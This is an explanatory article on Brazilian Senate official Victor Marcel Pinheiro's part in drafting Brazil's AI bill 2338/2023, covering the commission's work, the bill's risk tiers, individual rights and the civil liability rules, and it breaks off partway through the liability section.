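# Victor Marcel Pinheiro and Brazil's AI bills: risk rules and civil liability

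## Who is Victor Marcel Pinheiro, and what part did he play in Brazil's AI bill?

Victor Marcel Pinheiro is a Brazilian lawyer, legal academic and official of the Federal Senate, the upper house of Brazil's National Congress. In 2022 he was one of 18 legal experts on the Commission of Jurists, which the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed to write a replacement for three pending bills on artificial intelligence. Pacheco introduced their draft in 2023 as Bill 2338/2023, now Brazil's main AI bill. The bill places stricter duties on companies and public bodies that supply or operate riskier AI systems, gives rights to people affected by AI systems, and includes a chapter on civil liability that sets out who pays for harm. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

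There is little evidence of Pinheiro's own views on these issues. He spoke briefly in the commission's public meetings and did most of his work in private ones, and the resulting text is the joint work of eighteen people.

### A Senate official among the jurists

When the commission opened on 30 March 2022, Pinheiro said he was there as a citizen, a public servant of the Senate, a lawyer and an academic, according to the meeting's minutes and transcript (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Maia Neto (2023), a Senate colleague, thanks him in a master's dissertation as coordinator of the Assessoria Técnico-Legislativa, the Senate's technical legislative advisory office, and as one of the dissertation's examiners. Maia Neto credits the office's staff with the technical conduct of the legislative process, which suggests that the office deals with legislative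 procedure as much as with the content of bills.

Pinheiro's usual title is legislative consultant (*consultor legislativo*). Consultants are permanent, non-partisan officials who write studies and draft bills when senators ask for them. For the AI bill, for example, the Senate's Legislative Consultancy was asked to compare the authorities that regulate AI in 31 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and produced a study of more than 600 pages. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, includes a condensed version.

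The same consultant may write a strict bill for one senator and a lenient bill for another, and do both well. The wording of a bill is therefore good evidence of what the senator wanted, but almost no evidence of what the consultant believes. A draft that Pinheiro prepared for a senator would be evidence of his skill, and perhaps of which options he thought legally sound, but not of which he preferred.

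Pacheco, however, named the commission's members as experts in their own right. Besides Pinheiro, they included another person from the Senate's staff, Frederico Quadros D'Almeida, whom the commission's rapporteur described as a Senate consultant and who supplied technical notes throughout, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

### The three bills it had to replace

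The commission had to prepare a substitute text (*substitutivo*), which replaces the full wording of one or more bills. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* names the sponsors of the three bills: Senator Styvenson Valentim for Bill 5051/2019, Deputy Eduardo Bismarck for Bill 21/2020 and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo for Bill 872/2021. All three bills aimed to set general principles and guidelines for AI in Brazil. Bill 21/2020 carried the most political weight because the Chamber of Deputies had already passed it in 2021.

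Bill 21/2020 mainly listed values. One article set out the foundations of AI policy, and others added principles and guidelines, including transparency about the general criteria that guide how a system is applied and monitored. Under such a law, a company knows which values it must respect, but courts and sector regulators work out later what those values require. It is also easy to propose additions to the lists. At a hearing in April 2022, Mariane Schettert, speaking for service-sector companies, proposed adding training and education to the list of foundations and expanding the item on preparing the labour market. Nobody objected, and there seems little reason to, since another item in a list of values requires nothing of a company until somebody turns it into a duty.

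A more specific provision dealt with text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of material to find patterns. Allan Rocha de Souza, a copyright scholar, told the same hearing that Brazilian researchers who do this work operate at the edge of legality, so foreign partners end up running the analysis. Souza was glad the bill addressed the topic, but thought the wording needed work and would have preferred a separate law that could be passed faster.

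Most of the witnesses who addressed the question wanted the bill to contain concrete provisions and not just principles, according to the commission's Relatório Final. Luca Belli, a law professor at the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio, described the choice as one between a useless law and a law that people could translate into specific, intelligible obligations. A minority wanted the bill to keep to general matters, and some asked for more time. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the Superior Court of Justice judge who chaired the commission, had made a reasonable case for a general bill on the opening day. He said that the technology was young and that it was risky to answer questions nobody had yet framed.

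Fabrício da Mota Alves, another member of the commission, raised another objection to vagueness. If Congress did not settle who supervises AI, he argued, the courts would end up doing it badly, because they would take on regulatory powers that are not properly theirs. Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, who represented technology manufacturers, agreed because case law takes a long time to settle, and uncertainty in the meantime raises the cost of investment. Part of industry therefore joined rights groups in wanting detailed rules, provided that low-risk uses stayed lightly regulated.

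The commission chose a detailed approach. Presenting the result in December 2022, the rapporteur called the Chamber's initiative pioneering for its use of internationally recognised principles and said the jurists had tried to build on it. They kept a long list of principles and added rights, duties, a supervisory authority and penalties.

### How the commission worked

Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022, by Act No. 4 of that year. Cueva presided, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, served as rapporteur, the member who assembles and presents the text. The other sixteen members included the data protection scholars Danilo Doneda and Bruno Bioni, the consumer lawyer Claudia Lima Marques, and Miriam Wimmer of the National Data Protection Authority. The commission had 120 days from its opening meeting to finish its work.

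They first heard from more than fifty speakers on twelve panels, which ran for more than thirty hours over four days (28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May). They also received 102 written submissions from companies, public bodies, universities, civil society groups and individuals. An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June, with speakers from the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission, along with academics including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

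Drafting began before the listening was over. On 18 May the members took stock of the hearings and split into five subgroups:

| Subgroup | Coordinator |
|---|---|
| Concepts, foundations and principles | Clara Iglesias Keller |
| Rights and governance rules | Miriam Wimmer |
| Risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment | Bruno Bioni |
| Measures to encourage innovation | Mariana Valente |
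| Supervision and enforcement | Danilo Doneda |

Civil liability had its own hearing panel and seminar session but not its own subgroup, so it is harder to tell who shaped that chapter.

On 14 July the Senate's president extended the commission's deadline by 120 days, and the members met privately through August, September and the last weeks of the year. They approved the report unanimously on 1 December and delivered it to Pacheco five days later, with a dedication to Doneda, who had died that week. In Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Mota Alves jokes that the report, at more than 900 pages, would entertain students for a long time. The explanatory memorandum and the draft bill, which has a little over forty articles, take up about fifty pages. Most of the rest consists of what other people told the commission and the survey of foreign regulators.

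### What Pinheiro said on the opening day

Pinheiro's statement of 30 March 2022 is the closest thing to a personal position in the commission's early record. He mainly argued that a technically complicated debate should not lose sight of its political side, which he called *politicidade*. He built on a remark by Ana Frazão, a fellow member, that regulating AI means managing a series of trade-offs. If so, expertise alone cannot produce the right rule, because somebody has to decide what to give up. He connected this to human autonomy, to how people choose their paths and how others influence them.

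He then said that there was no settled international standard to follow, in binding law or in softer guidelines, only proposals under discussion. That was accurate in March 2022, when the European Union's AI Act was still a draft. Among the other members, Cueva pointed to the European work on risk as a useful indication, and Bioni wanted to hear from the global south as well as the north. Pinheiro emphasized Brazil's own experience: the Marco Civil da Internet, its 2014 internet law; the 2018 general data protection law; and the constitution as the Supreme Court interprets it.

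He gave a reason for this that no one before him had offered. He said surveys show that Brazilians are comparatively distrustful of state institutions, and the commission was about to regulate the state's use of AI as well as private use. He thought the country's traditions of free expression and of handling public affairs also made the task harder. He did not say what should follow. Distrust of the state could justify strict limits on government AI, or caution about giving a new regulator wide powers.

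### Panel 4 and his question about credit scores

On 29 April 2022, Pinheiro and Mariana Valente moderated the fourth panel by video. The panel covered the economic and social setting of AI and its benefits. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Pinheiro introduced it as a chance to learn about benefits and "some of the associated risks" in areas from consumption and health care to free expression and democracy.

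Most of the speakers came from business. Rosilda Prates and Camargo represented P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers. Samanta Oliveira, data protection officer of the online marketplace Mercado Livre in Brazil, spoke for an association of companies that sell offline services through the internet. Schettert spoke for the service sector, and Rogéria Leoni Cruz for the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo. Souza spoke about copyright. Camargo asked that both regulatory duties and liability depend on the risk of each use, and contrasted a driverless vehicle sowing seed on a farm with one on a public street. Cruz warned that medical algorithms do not show the reasoning behind a prediction, and that hospitals therefore have to think in advance about what happens when a prediction is wrong.

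Valente asked the panel broad questions about how a law could deal with bias, discrimination and gaps in information, and whether data mining belonged in this bill. Pinheiro asked only about explaining to people why an AI system had produced a given decision or suggestion about them. He noted that nearly every speaker before the commission had raised both this and transparency. He thought Brazil had already made some progress on this through its 2011 law on the *Cadastro Positivo*, a register of people's payment histories that lenders use to assess credit, and through later rulings of the Superior Court of Justice. The progress concerned profiling, which he described as sorting people into patterns of consumption and social behaviour. He called it one of the burning issues in AI regulation. He asked Oliveira and Schettert in particular what their sectors had learned from explaining scores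 and profiles to the people concerned.

Pinheiro did not get much of an answer. The chair had limited closing remarks to about three minutes, and Oliveira used some of hers to describe how banks and payment companies report standardised information to the credit bureaus, which build their scoring models from it. She saw this as an opportunity, but she was describing data passed between firms, and Pinheiro had asked about explanations to individuals. Schettert took up Cruz's point that AI cannot give the reasons for its answers, and added that it lacks ethical judgement and empathy. Cruz, who had not been Pinheiro's main addressee, came closest to answering him, if anyone did. She suggested that the law should guarantee some way to find out which information had mattered to a result.

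The commission's draft later included a right to an explanation of an AI system's decision, recommendation or prediction. Pinheiro's question shouldn't be credited for this, because explainability was already a heading in the work plan that the members approved on 30 March, and by his own account almost everyone was talking about it. His choice of precedent was more distinctive. Oliveira had cited the European Union's proposals as a source of inspiration more than once that morning, whereas Pinheiro cited Brazilian credit law and Brazilian judgments, as he had urged a month before.

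### His part in the drafting, and whose opinions the draft contains

After the subgroups formed on 18 May, the members began writing provisions and merging them into one text. Besides the five coordinators, the final report lists seven members as active participants in this work: Claudia Lima Marques, Mota Alves, Estela Aranha, Frazão, "Victor Marcel", Juliano Maranhão and Thiago Sombra. "Victor Marcel" is Pinheiro; the report omits his surname here. At the meeting of 1 December 2022, Mendes thanked the same seven for their part in the discussions and drafting, and for "countless comments and analyses".

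That is good evidence that Pinheiro helped write the draft, but it does not link him to any particular article. He coordinated no subgroup, and it is not known which passages he wrote or argued against. He also did not speak at the two December meetings where the commission approved its report and handed it over. His silence was not unusual. Cueva remarked on 6 December that the members had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings and very little in public ones, and Marques said much the same.

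The report was a unanimous compromise, so individual members' views also can't be inferred from it. Mendes told the commission that no one had dissented and that the report was a collective one rather than her own. Cueva said it reflected something like the average opinion of the members. Each of the eighteen members may have disliked a different part, and a member who lost an argument in September would still have had good reason to vote yes in December.

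The explanatory memorandum went to Pacheco in the name of the whole commission and does not exactly represent Pinheiro's own views. For example, on the opening day he endorsed Frazão's view that trade-offs are inherent in regulating AI, whereas the memorandum starts from the premise that there is no trade-off between protecting fundamental rights and fostering economic development. The two statements can be reconciled, because the memorandum defines a trade-off narrowly, as a choice in which one side excludes the other, while Frazão was speaking of regulatory choices in general, but their emphasis clearly differs.

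Work published under Pinheiro's own name would settle much of this, but no article or interview of his on Bill 21/2020 or the Senate's 2024 vote has been found. One may well exist in a Brazilian law journal or newspaper.

### From the jurists' draft to the Chamber of Deputies

In May 2023 Pacheco introduced the jurists' text under his own name as a new bill, Bill 2338/2023, rather than attaching it to the old bills. From then on, senators could change it. On 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, the Senate set up a Temporary Committee on AI to examine the bills connected with the commission's report. Senator Eduardo Gomes, who had backed the creation of the commission, became the committee's rapporteur. By 2024 he had two more bills to consider, one on principles for AI and another on the use of AI to assist doctors, lawyers and judges.

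After a suspension of several months, Gomes presented a new version on 28 November 2024, and the committee scheduled its vote for 3 December. Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry and from Google and Meta. The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December, twelve days after the new version appeared. Vilela, writing in a Brasília newspaper, listed Pacheco as the bill's author. That is procedurally correct, but it leaves out the jurists who wrote the first text and the senators who rewrote it.

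The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. In December 2025, the federal government sent Congress a complementary bill. As of December 2026, Bill 2338/2023 is still in the Chamber. If the deputies amend it, the Senate must consider their changes before it can go to the president for signature.

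## How does the bill sort AI systems by risk, and what has Pinheiro said about it?

Bill 2338/2023 sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, attaches extra duties to a longer list of high-risk uses, and sets lighter general duties for the rest. Pinheiro helped draft these rules as a member of the Commission of Jurists, but he has made no known statement for or against the risk categories. His only known signed work on the bill is a co-written book chapter about enforcement.

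### Why the jurists combined risk with rights

The commission went further than improving the list of principles in the Chamber's Bill 21/2020. The explanatory memorandum in the Senado Federal's final report gives two main reasons. First, AI already affects people every day, through the advertising they see and checks on whether they qualify for credit or a public programme, and the commission considered the individual the weakest party in these dealings. Second, it thought companies would invest more readily if they could predict how the authorities would interpret the law. Such predictability requires defined duties and a supervisor.

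The commission said it wanted to reconcile a risk-based approach with a rights-based one. Under the risk-based part, a company's obligations grow with the harm its system could do where it is used. The rights-based part gives everyone who deals with an AI system basic rights, such as being told about it, and stronger rights when a decision seriously affects them.

The bill's risk categories and individual rights make up for each other's weaknesses. The rights give people more to invoke if they are harmed by a system that nobody had thought to list. Without the categories, the law would depend on somebody noticing a problem and complaining, usually after the damage.

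The memorandum also gives reasons specific to Brazil. It describes a country with deep structural inequalities, racism central among them, and takes its definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which has the rank of a constitutional amendment in Brazil. The commission insisted that the draft was not a transplant of foreign law, which is fair for its content but less so for its regulatory tools. The memorandum cites American and European practice as the reason for giving impact assessments their own section, and the Senado Federal's record of the June 2022 seminar lists a European Commission official, Eike Gräf, on the panel about risk-based regulation.

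The commission had held a hearing on risk on the afternoon of 29 April 2022. Panel 6 covered how to grade risks, which risks are unacceptable, and the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a serious threat before anyone has proved how likely it is. None of the speakers represented a company or a trade association. According to the Senado Federal minutes, they were Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes of Data Privacy Brasil, the researcher Priscila Lauande Rodrigues, André Lucas Fernandes of the Recife institute IP.rec, and the professors João Paulo Cândia Veiga and Heloisa Estellita.

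That morning, on the panel that Pinheiro co-moderated, Camargo of the technology manufacturers' association had said that many factory uses of AI carry little risk and that excessive obligations could make them unviable. He also said that one product may contain dozens of AI systems from different suppliers, some of them very small firms. The draft judges risk by purpose, as he had asked. For example, it treats autonomous vehicles as high risk only where their use could physically endanger people.

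### The 2023 text in order

The risk chapter of *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, the bill Pacheco (2023) introduced, begins with a preliminary assessment. Article 13 requires the supplier to assess every AI system's degree of risk before putting the system on the market or into service. If the supplier concludes that the system is not high risk, it must keep a record of how it reached that conclusion. The supervisory authority may reclassify the system after giving notice, and may penalise an assessment that was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue.

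Article 14 sets out the prohibited uses, which the bill calls excessive risk. They are:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to behave in ways harmful to their health or safety, or contrary to the foundations of the law
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of specific groups, such as children or disabled people, to the same effect
- universal scoring of people by public authorities, based on social behaviour or personality, to decide access to goods, services and public policies "in an illegitimate or disproportionate way".

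The last ban is weaker than it looks because it applies only to the state, and a public body could defend its scoring system as legitimate and proportionate.

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a street camera against a database. Article 15 allows its continuous use for public security in publicly accessible places only if a specific federal law provides for it and a judge authorises it in connection with an individual criminal case. Even then, police could use it only to pursue crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to search for victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress. The article would therefore ban this use until Congress passed the separate law. Article 16 leaves further regulation of excessive-risk systems to the authority.

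Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk uses, including safety devices in critical infrastructure, access to education, hiring and managing workers, eligibility for essential services, credit scoring, emergency response, the courts, health care, biometric identification, several kinds of police work, and border control.

Article 18 allows the authority to add uses to either list if they meet at least one of nine criteria, such as large scale, effects on a vulnerable group, harm that is hard to reverse, or a low degree of explainability. One criterion covers any system that could negatively affect the exercise of rights or the use of a service, and it is hard to think of an important system that it would exclude. The procedure is more demanding than the criteria, because the authority must consult the sector's regulator, hold a public consultation and a hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact.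 The article refers to identifying new cases but doesn't mention removing old ones.

Article 19 requires all suppliers and operators to have internal governance processes that keep systems safe and respect people's rights, including transparency measures when a system interacts with people. For high-risk systems, Article 20 also requires technical documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, measures against discriminatory bias, and human supervision.

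Articles 22 to 26 require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems. A team with technical and legal knowledge must identify the risks to people's rights, weigh their likelihood and severity, set out measures against them, and keep the assessment up to date. The conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets. The commission's memorandum explains that the commission wanted public deliberation about the level of risk, so it also proposed a public database of assessments.

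### An example: software that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks CVs, and a retail chain uses it to choose whom to interview. The software company is the supplier and must classify the program before selling it. The program is high risk because article 17 lists recruitment, screening and filtering of candidates, so the duties in article 20 apply and an impact assessment is compulsory. The retailer, as operator, also has governance duties.

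Article 7 entitles an applicant to know, before she applies, that the process is automated, what the system does, who operates it, what kinds of personal data it uses and what part humans play in the decision.

If the retailer rejects her, she can ask for an explanation under article 8. The explanation must cover the main factors behind her result and the data used, with their weighting where appropriate. The retailer must provide it free, in language she can understand, within fifteen days, which it may extend once by another fifteen.

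She may then challenge the result under article 9 and have wrong or outdated data corrected. She can also challenge the method, for instance if the ranking relies on statistically unreliable inferences. Under article 10 she can ask for a human to review the decision. If that is demonstrably impossible, the operator must provide an effective alternative. Article 12 protects her against indirect discrimination. A program that marks down certain postcodes could breach it if the effect falls mainly on Black applicants and the company has no reasonable justification.

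None of this entitles her to the job or even an interview. A human reviewer may look at the file for two minutes and confirm the rejection.

In the 2023 text, anyone affected by an AI system can ask for an explanation. They can also challenge a result or request human review, depending on how seriously the result affects them. None of these rights requires the system to be on the high-risk list.

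### What the Senate changed by December 2024

The Senate's Temporary Committee approved its version after nearly 200 amendments and a deal between the parties, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The main differences in the risk rules are these:

| Subject | 2023 text | Text passed in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for every system; the supplier carries it out (art. 13) | Generally optional (art. 12) |
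| Prohibited uses | Harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, state social scoring (art. 14) | Adds autonomous weapons, predicting crime from a person's traits, and systems for producing child sexual abuse material (art. 13) |
| Remote biometric identification | Police use needs a separate federal law and a judge's authorisation (art. 15) | Banned in real time in public places, with exceptions written into the bill (art. 13) |
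| High-risk list | Fourteen uses, including credit scoring and biometric identification in general (art. 17) | No separate item for credit scoring; the biometric item centres on emotion recognition (art. 14) |
| Explanation, challenge and human review | Not tied to the high-risk list (arts. 8–10) | For people affected by high-risk systems (art. 6) |
| General-purpose and generative systems | The supplier's assessment must cover the uses it indicates (art. 13) | The developer must assess expected risks, including systemic risk, with further duties where that risk exists (arts. 29–30) |

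During 2024, senators also added social media platforms' content recommendation algorithms to the high-risk list, but removed them in December as part of the deal.

The high-risk duties apply even though the preliminary assessment is optional. The CV program is still on the high-risk list, so its supplier must do an impact assessment whether or not it did the preliminary one. The drawback is that in less obvious cases, a company may decide that its system is low risk and keep no record of why. Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment to make it clearer that the preliminary assessment is optional.

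The change to individual rights probably matters more for the rejected applicant. She keeps her rights to an explanation and a human review, but only because recruitment is high risk. The 2024 text exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or don't influence the decision. A supplier could argue that its program only puts applications in order and that people make the decision. If that argument succeeded, she would lose both her strongest rights and the duties owed to her.

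The Senate required developers of generative systems, which produce text, images and other content, to carry out the assessment that is optional for most others. It did so because developers can't fully list the eventual uses of these models, which makes them hard to classify by purpose.

### What Pinheiro has said

Pinheiro mentioned risk only briefly in his recorded remarks in 2022. His introduction to Panel 4 referred to risks in general terms, and his opening-day remarks fit a risk-based law no better than other kinds of law.

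Pinheiro's question to the panel about credit scores is more relevant to risk classification, because the jurists' draft made credit scoring a high-risk use and the Senate later dropped the separate item. But he asked about explanations and didn't propose any risk category, so we can't tell from it whether he agreed with either decision.

Pinheiro and Fabrício da Mota Alves wrote the signed chapter, on the bill's enforcement mechanisms, in *Inteligência Artificial* (Bioni, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a collection edited by four members of the commission. Ana Frazão wrote the chapter on risk classification, and Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, who had spoken on Panel 6, wrote the one on impact assessments. The subject of Pinheiro's chapter is not evidence that he favours the risk tiers, though enforcement matters to the risk rules because a company's own classification means little if no authority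 can correct it.

### The objections, and how well the replies work

The Senate committee heard arguments against detailed risk rules on 1 July 2024, as recorded in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Most of the speakers present came from business groups, including the National Confederation of Industry and the software companies' association. Senator Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut and science minister, chaired the hearing and argued for a law based on principles. He said that a use that is high risk today may be low risk tomorrow, and that a technology company can easily leave a country that restricts it too much. He wanted a council of regulators, companies, academics and civil society to keep the risk tables up to date outside the statute.

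Pontes called regulating by risk the correct way to work, but he disagreed with the jurists over who should write the list. Article 18 already partly addressed his complaint about obsolescence by letting an authority extend the list, but a use that had become safe would stay on it until Congress removed it.

Patricia Peck, a digital law specialist and member of the national cybersecurity committee, said companies would struggle to classify their systems correctly, and that a later reclassification could add costs to a long-term investment or even turn a lawful system into a banned one. She acknowledged that the draft gave companies a chance to defend themselves. She thought the biometric exceptions were written for the police and left shopping centres, schools, sports arenas and farms that use drones unsure of their legal position. She also thought the draft had too little on basic security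 requirements, such as protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from.

Her worry about reclassification is reasonable, but removing the power to reclassify would let each company have the final say on its own duties. A generous compliance period would address much of the cost and keep that check.

Industry remained concerned about cost after the Senate vote. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, examined the approved text for its effects on companies and called for clear regulation that promotes innovation without compromising safety and fundamental rights. The jurists had described their own aims in much the same way, so the dispute is about how much regulation those aims require. In his preface to the book by Bioni and colleagues, Pacheco answers that the burden is proportional to the danger of the system. He contrasts the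 bill with Europe's long and rigid law and a short, permissive one in Texas. He is defending his own bill, however, and proportionality does little to help a small firm whose only product is on the high-risk list.

Civil society groups have mostly objected that companies have too much freedom. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital rights organisations, wants the preliminary assessment to be compulsory again. It argues that this would not hold back innovation, because article 1 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. It adds that small and medium-sized firms could get a lighter assessment, but those selling high-risk systems would have to meet the same requirements as everyone else.

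The reply about research is only partly convincing. The exemption protects laboratories, but a start-up faces the burden as soon as it starts selling. A lighter form for small firms is a better suggestion, and it would keep a record of borderline decisions with only a modest burden. On balance, the coalition has the stronger case, since an authority can hardly check a classification that nobody wrote down.

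In a joint submission on the committee's preliminary text, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups criticised the lists themselves. They argued that the risk categories ignored violations already committed against marginalised people in Brazil. They also objected to the rules on police facial recognition, called the provisions on autonomous weapons surprisingly permissive, and asked for part of the original high-risk list to be restored. The final text partly addressed their concerns by banning autonomous weapons. On facial recognition, Peck asked for more room for private security, whereas the groups were worried about the uses that the draft already allowed.

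Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has since proposed changes to the high-risk rules and the impact assessment procedure, and says that Brazil can protect fundamental rights while promoting research and innovation. The deputies have yet to choose between these proposals. In June 2026 their rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the elections.

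## Who pays when an AI system causes harm, and where does Pinheiro stand?

The rule on who pays has changed with each version of the legislation. The Chamber's Bill 21/2020 favoured making victims prove that a company was at fault. The jurists' draft, which became Bill 2338/2023, would have made companies pay for harm from high-risk systems even if they had been careful. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 leaves most cases to existing Brazilian law but makes them easier for victims to prove. Pinheiro has no known article, speech or interview on the subject, so his position is unknown.

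### The law that already applies

Articles 186 and 927 of the Civil Code require anyone who causes harm through an unlawful act to repair it. Under this fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), the victim normally has to prove the harm, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that the defendant acted carelessly or intentionally.

The sole paragraph of article 927 of the Civil Code provides for strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*), under which the defendant pays even if it did nothing wrong. It applies when another statute requires it or when the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates a risk to other people's rights. The Code doesn't list these activities, so a court would have to decide whether, for example, running a hiring program is one of them.

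The Consumer Code has its own strict liability rule for defective products and services, in articles 12 to 14. A customer hurt by an appliance doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the appliance had no defect. Doctors and other independent professionals are liable only if they were at fault. Article 17 extends the Code's protection to bystanders injured by a defective product.

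According to the hearing transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), Gisela Sampaio, a civil law professor and practising lawyer, told the commission in May 2022 she was sure that the Consumer Code had led Brazilian courts to hear more strict liability cases than fault cases. She said the old textbook description of fault as the rule and strict liability as the exception no longer holds. She had no count of cases, but none of the other specialists disagreed.

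### The dispute over Bill 21/2020

The original Bill 21/2020 made developers and operators of AI systems answerable for the systems' decisions as the law provides, according to their roles, but didn't choose between fault-based and strict liability. The Chamber passed Deputy Luisa Canziani's version on 29 September 2021. Under its article 6, item VI, rules on the liability of developers and operators should be fault-based unless a law provided otherwise, as Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto (2022) explain in *O marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. The rules should also consider how far each party actually took part, and whether it could point to reasonable efforts in line with international standards and good market practice. The bill kept strict liability for consumer cases and for public bodies.

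The usual argument for fault-based liability is that strict liability discourages investment. Even a careful developer can't foresee everything a learning system will do, so it can't predict what it may owe. Fornasier (2022), in *Questões fundamentais acerca da responsabilidade civil da inteligência artificial*, took this worry seriously but didn't side with the Chamber. He hypothesized that a law relying only on fault or only on strict liability could leave some victims without compensation or discourage companies from innovating.

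Critics of the clause warned of "generalised irresponsibility" in an open letter to the Senate, which the legal news site Consultor Jurídico reported in October 2021. According to Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto, a victim would have to show who in a chain of designers, programmers, operators and users had been careless, with little information about how the system worked.

The letter proposed a replacement that Deputy Bohn Gass had already put to the Chamber without success. Under his wording, the liability rule in each case would depend on the type of AI, the risk it created, its autonomy from human beings and the nature of the parties. Ehrardt Júnior and França Netto don't name the signatories, and there is no evidence elsewhere that Pinheiro was one of them. They do cite critical articles from 2021 by Laura Schertel Mendes, Ana Frazão and Filipe Medon, all of whom Pacheco later appointed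 to the commission.

Anderson Schreiber, a civil law professor at Rio de Janeiro's state university, opposed the clause on legal grounds in a letter to the commission. Schreiber (2022), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados pela Inteligência Artificial*, argued that the clause was hardly a rule, because it only recommended a preference to future legislators, who could ignore it. He argued that it also conflicted with the Civil Code and the Consumer Code, which already imposed strict liability for risky activities and for consumer accidents. He also thought that one rule for all AI made as little sense as one rule for every use of medicine.

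His first objection is convincing, but it makes the clause look less dangerous than the open letter did. The exception for other laws could well have covered article 927, in which case a victim could still have argued that the defendant's activity was inherently risky. Companies would have replied that Congress had just expressed a preference for fault, and the courts would have had to decide.

### What the specialists told the commission

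The commission held its hearing on civil liability, Panel 10, on 13 May 2022. Danilo Doneda and Medon moderated, and Schreiber, Sampaio, Caitlin Mulholland and Nelson Rosenvald spoke. All four speakers rejected the Chamber's preference for fault-based liability. Mulholland, a professor at Rio's Catholic university, argued that many systems are opaque, so a victim who has to prove careless conduct may have no evidence of it.

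The panel didn't want a single strict rule for all AI either. Sampaio compared a fully self-driving car with an app that recommends medical treatment. She expected courts to hold the car's maker strictly liable, and probably its owner too, because the Superior Court of Justice already holds owners of ordinary cars liable for other people's bad driving. A doctor who follows the app's recommendation still makes the decision, so the doctor would be liable only if at fault. She thought the app developer's liability would depend largely on how harmful a bad recommendation could be.

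Rosenvald, of the Brazilian Institute of Civil Liability Studies, questioned the vocabulary. Some lawyers take fault-based liability to mean a careless state of mind, while others take it to mean the breach of an objective duty. The law can also presume fault and leave the defendant to disprove it. He placed the Consumer Code between fault-based and strict liability because it requires a defect but not fault. That leaves a gap if a robot causes harm while working exactly as designed. He proposed defining more failures as defects, such as the lack of an emergency off switch or a developer's failure to update software that is still on the market.

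He also suggested treating an AI system like an employee. Articles 932 and 933 of the Civil Code make employers pay for harm that their staff cause at work, even if the employer chose and supervised them well. On the same basis, a hospital would pay for harm caused by a surgical robot it uses.

Medon asked whether strict liability discourages innovation. Mulholland replied that people had predicted the same of the Consumer Code in 1990, but industry had kept developing products. She added that companies could still defend themselves by showing that something else caused the harm, and that knowing the rule in advance helped them plan. This is a fair answer to the claim that strict liability stops innovation altogether, but we can't tell from it which products companies never launched. The Consumer Code also lets companies defend themselves by showing that there was no defect, which a purely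 risk-based rule would not.

Clara Iglesias Keller, a commission member, asked how anyone could prove harm from such systems under either rule. Mulholland and Sampaio thought proving the cause would be even harder. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove fault but must still show that the system caused the harm, and several causes may combine when a person acts on a machine's output. Rosenvald favoured collective lawsuits, citing a case that prosecutors in Rio brought against a company for varying prices and access by location. The company's trade secrets were an obstacle to explaining how it did so.

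Mulholland and Sampaio both supported compulsory insurance. Schreiber had long favoured insurance and compensation funds, but asked who would pay into a fund, who would manage it and which kind of insurance would work best. He thought those details were too specific for a general AI bill.

Three of the four advised the commission to leave civil liability out of the bill. Schreiber thought that liability rules detailed enough to be useful would dominate the bill. Mulholland called including them harmful and premature. Sampaio said specialists in other fields usually get liability wrong when they write it into their own statutes, citing the industrial property law, which confuses lost profits with unjust enrichment. Rosenvald was more open to legislation and suggested adding a regularly updated list of high-risk activities to the Civil Code's general clause to reduce judges' discretion.

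Nobody on the panel defended the Chamber's clause or spoke for a technology company. Their agreement is good evidence of what Brazilian civil liability specialists thought, but little evidence of how investors would have reacted. Some critics also disliked the terms of the debate. André Lucas Fernandes, who had spoken on the risk panel, sent the commission a reply to the hearings. In *Nem subjetiva, nem objetiva*, Fernandes (2022) called the choice between fault and strict liability a mistaken dichotomy.

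### What the jurists wrote

The commission included a liability chapter anyway. Article 27 of the 2023 bill requires a supplier or operator to fully repair any financial or moral harm its AI system causes to individuals or groups, however autonomous the system is. If the system is high-risk or excessive-risk, the supplier or operator is strictly liable. Otherwise, the supplier or operator is presumed to be at fault unless it proves that it wasn't.

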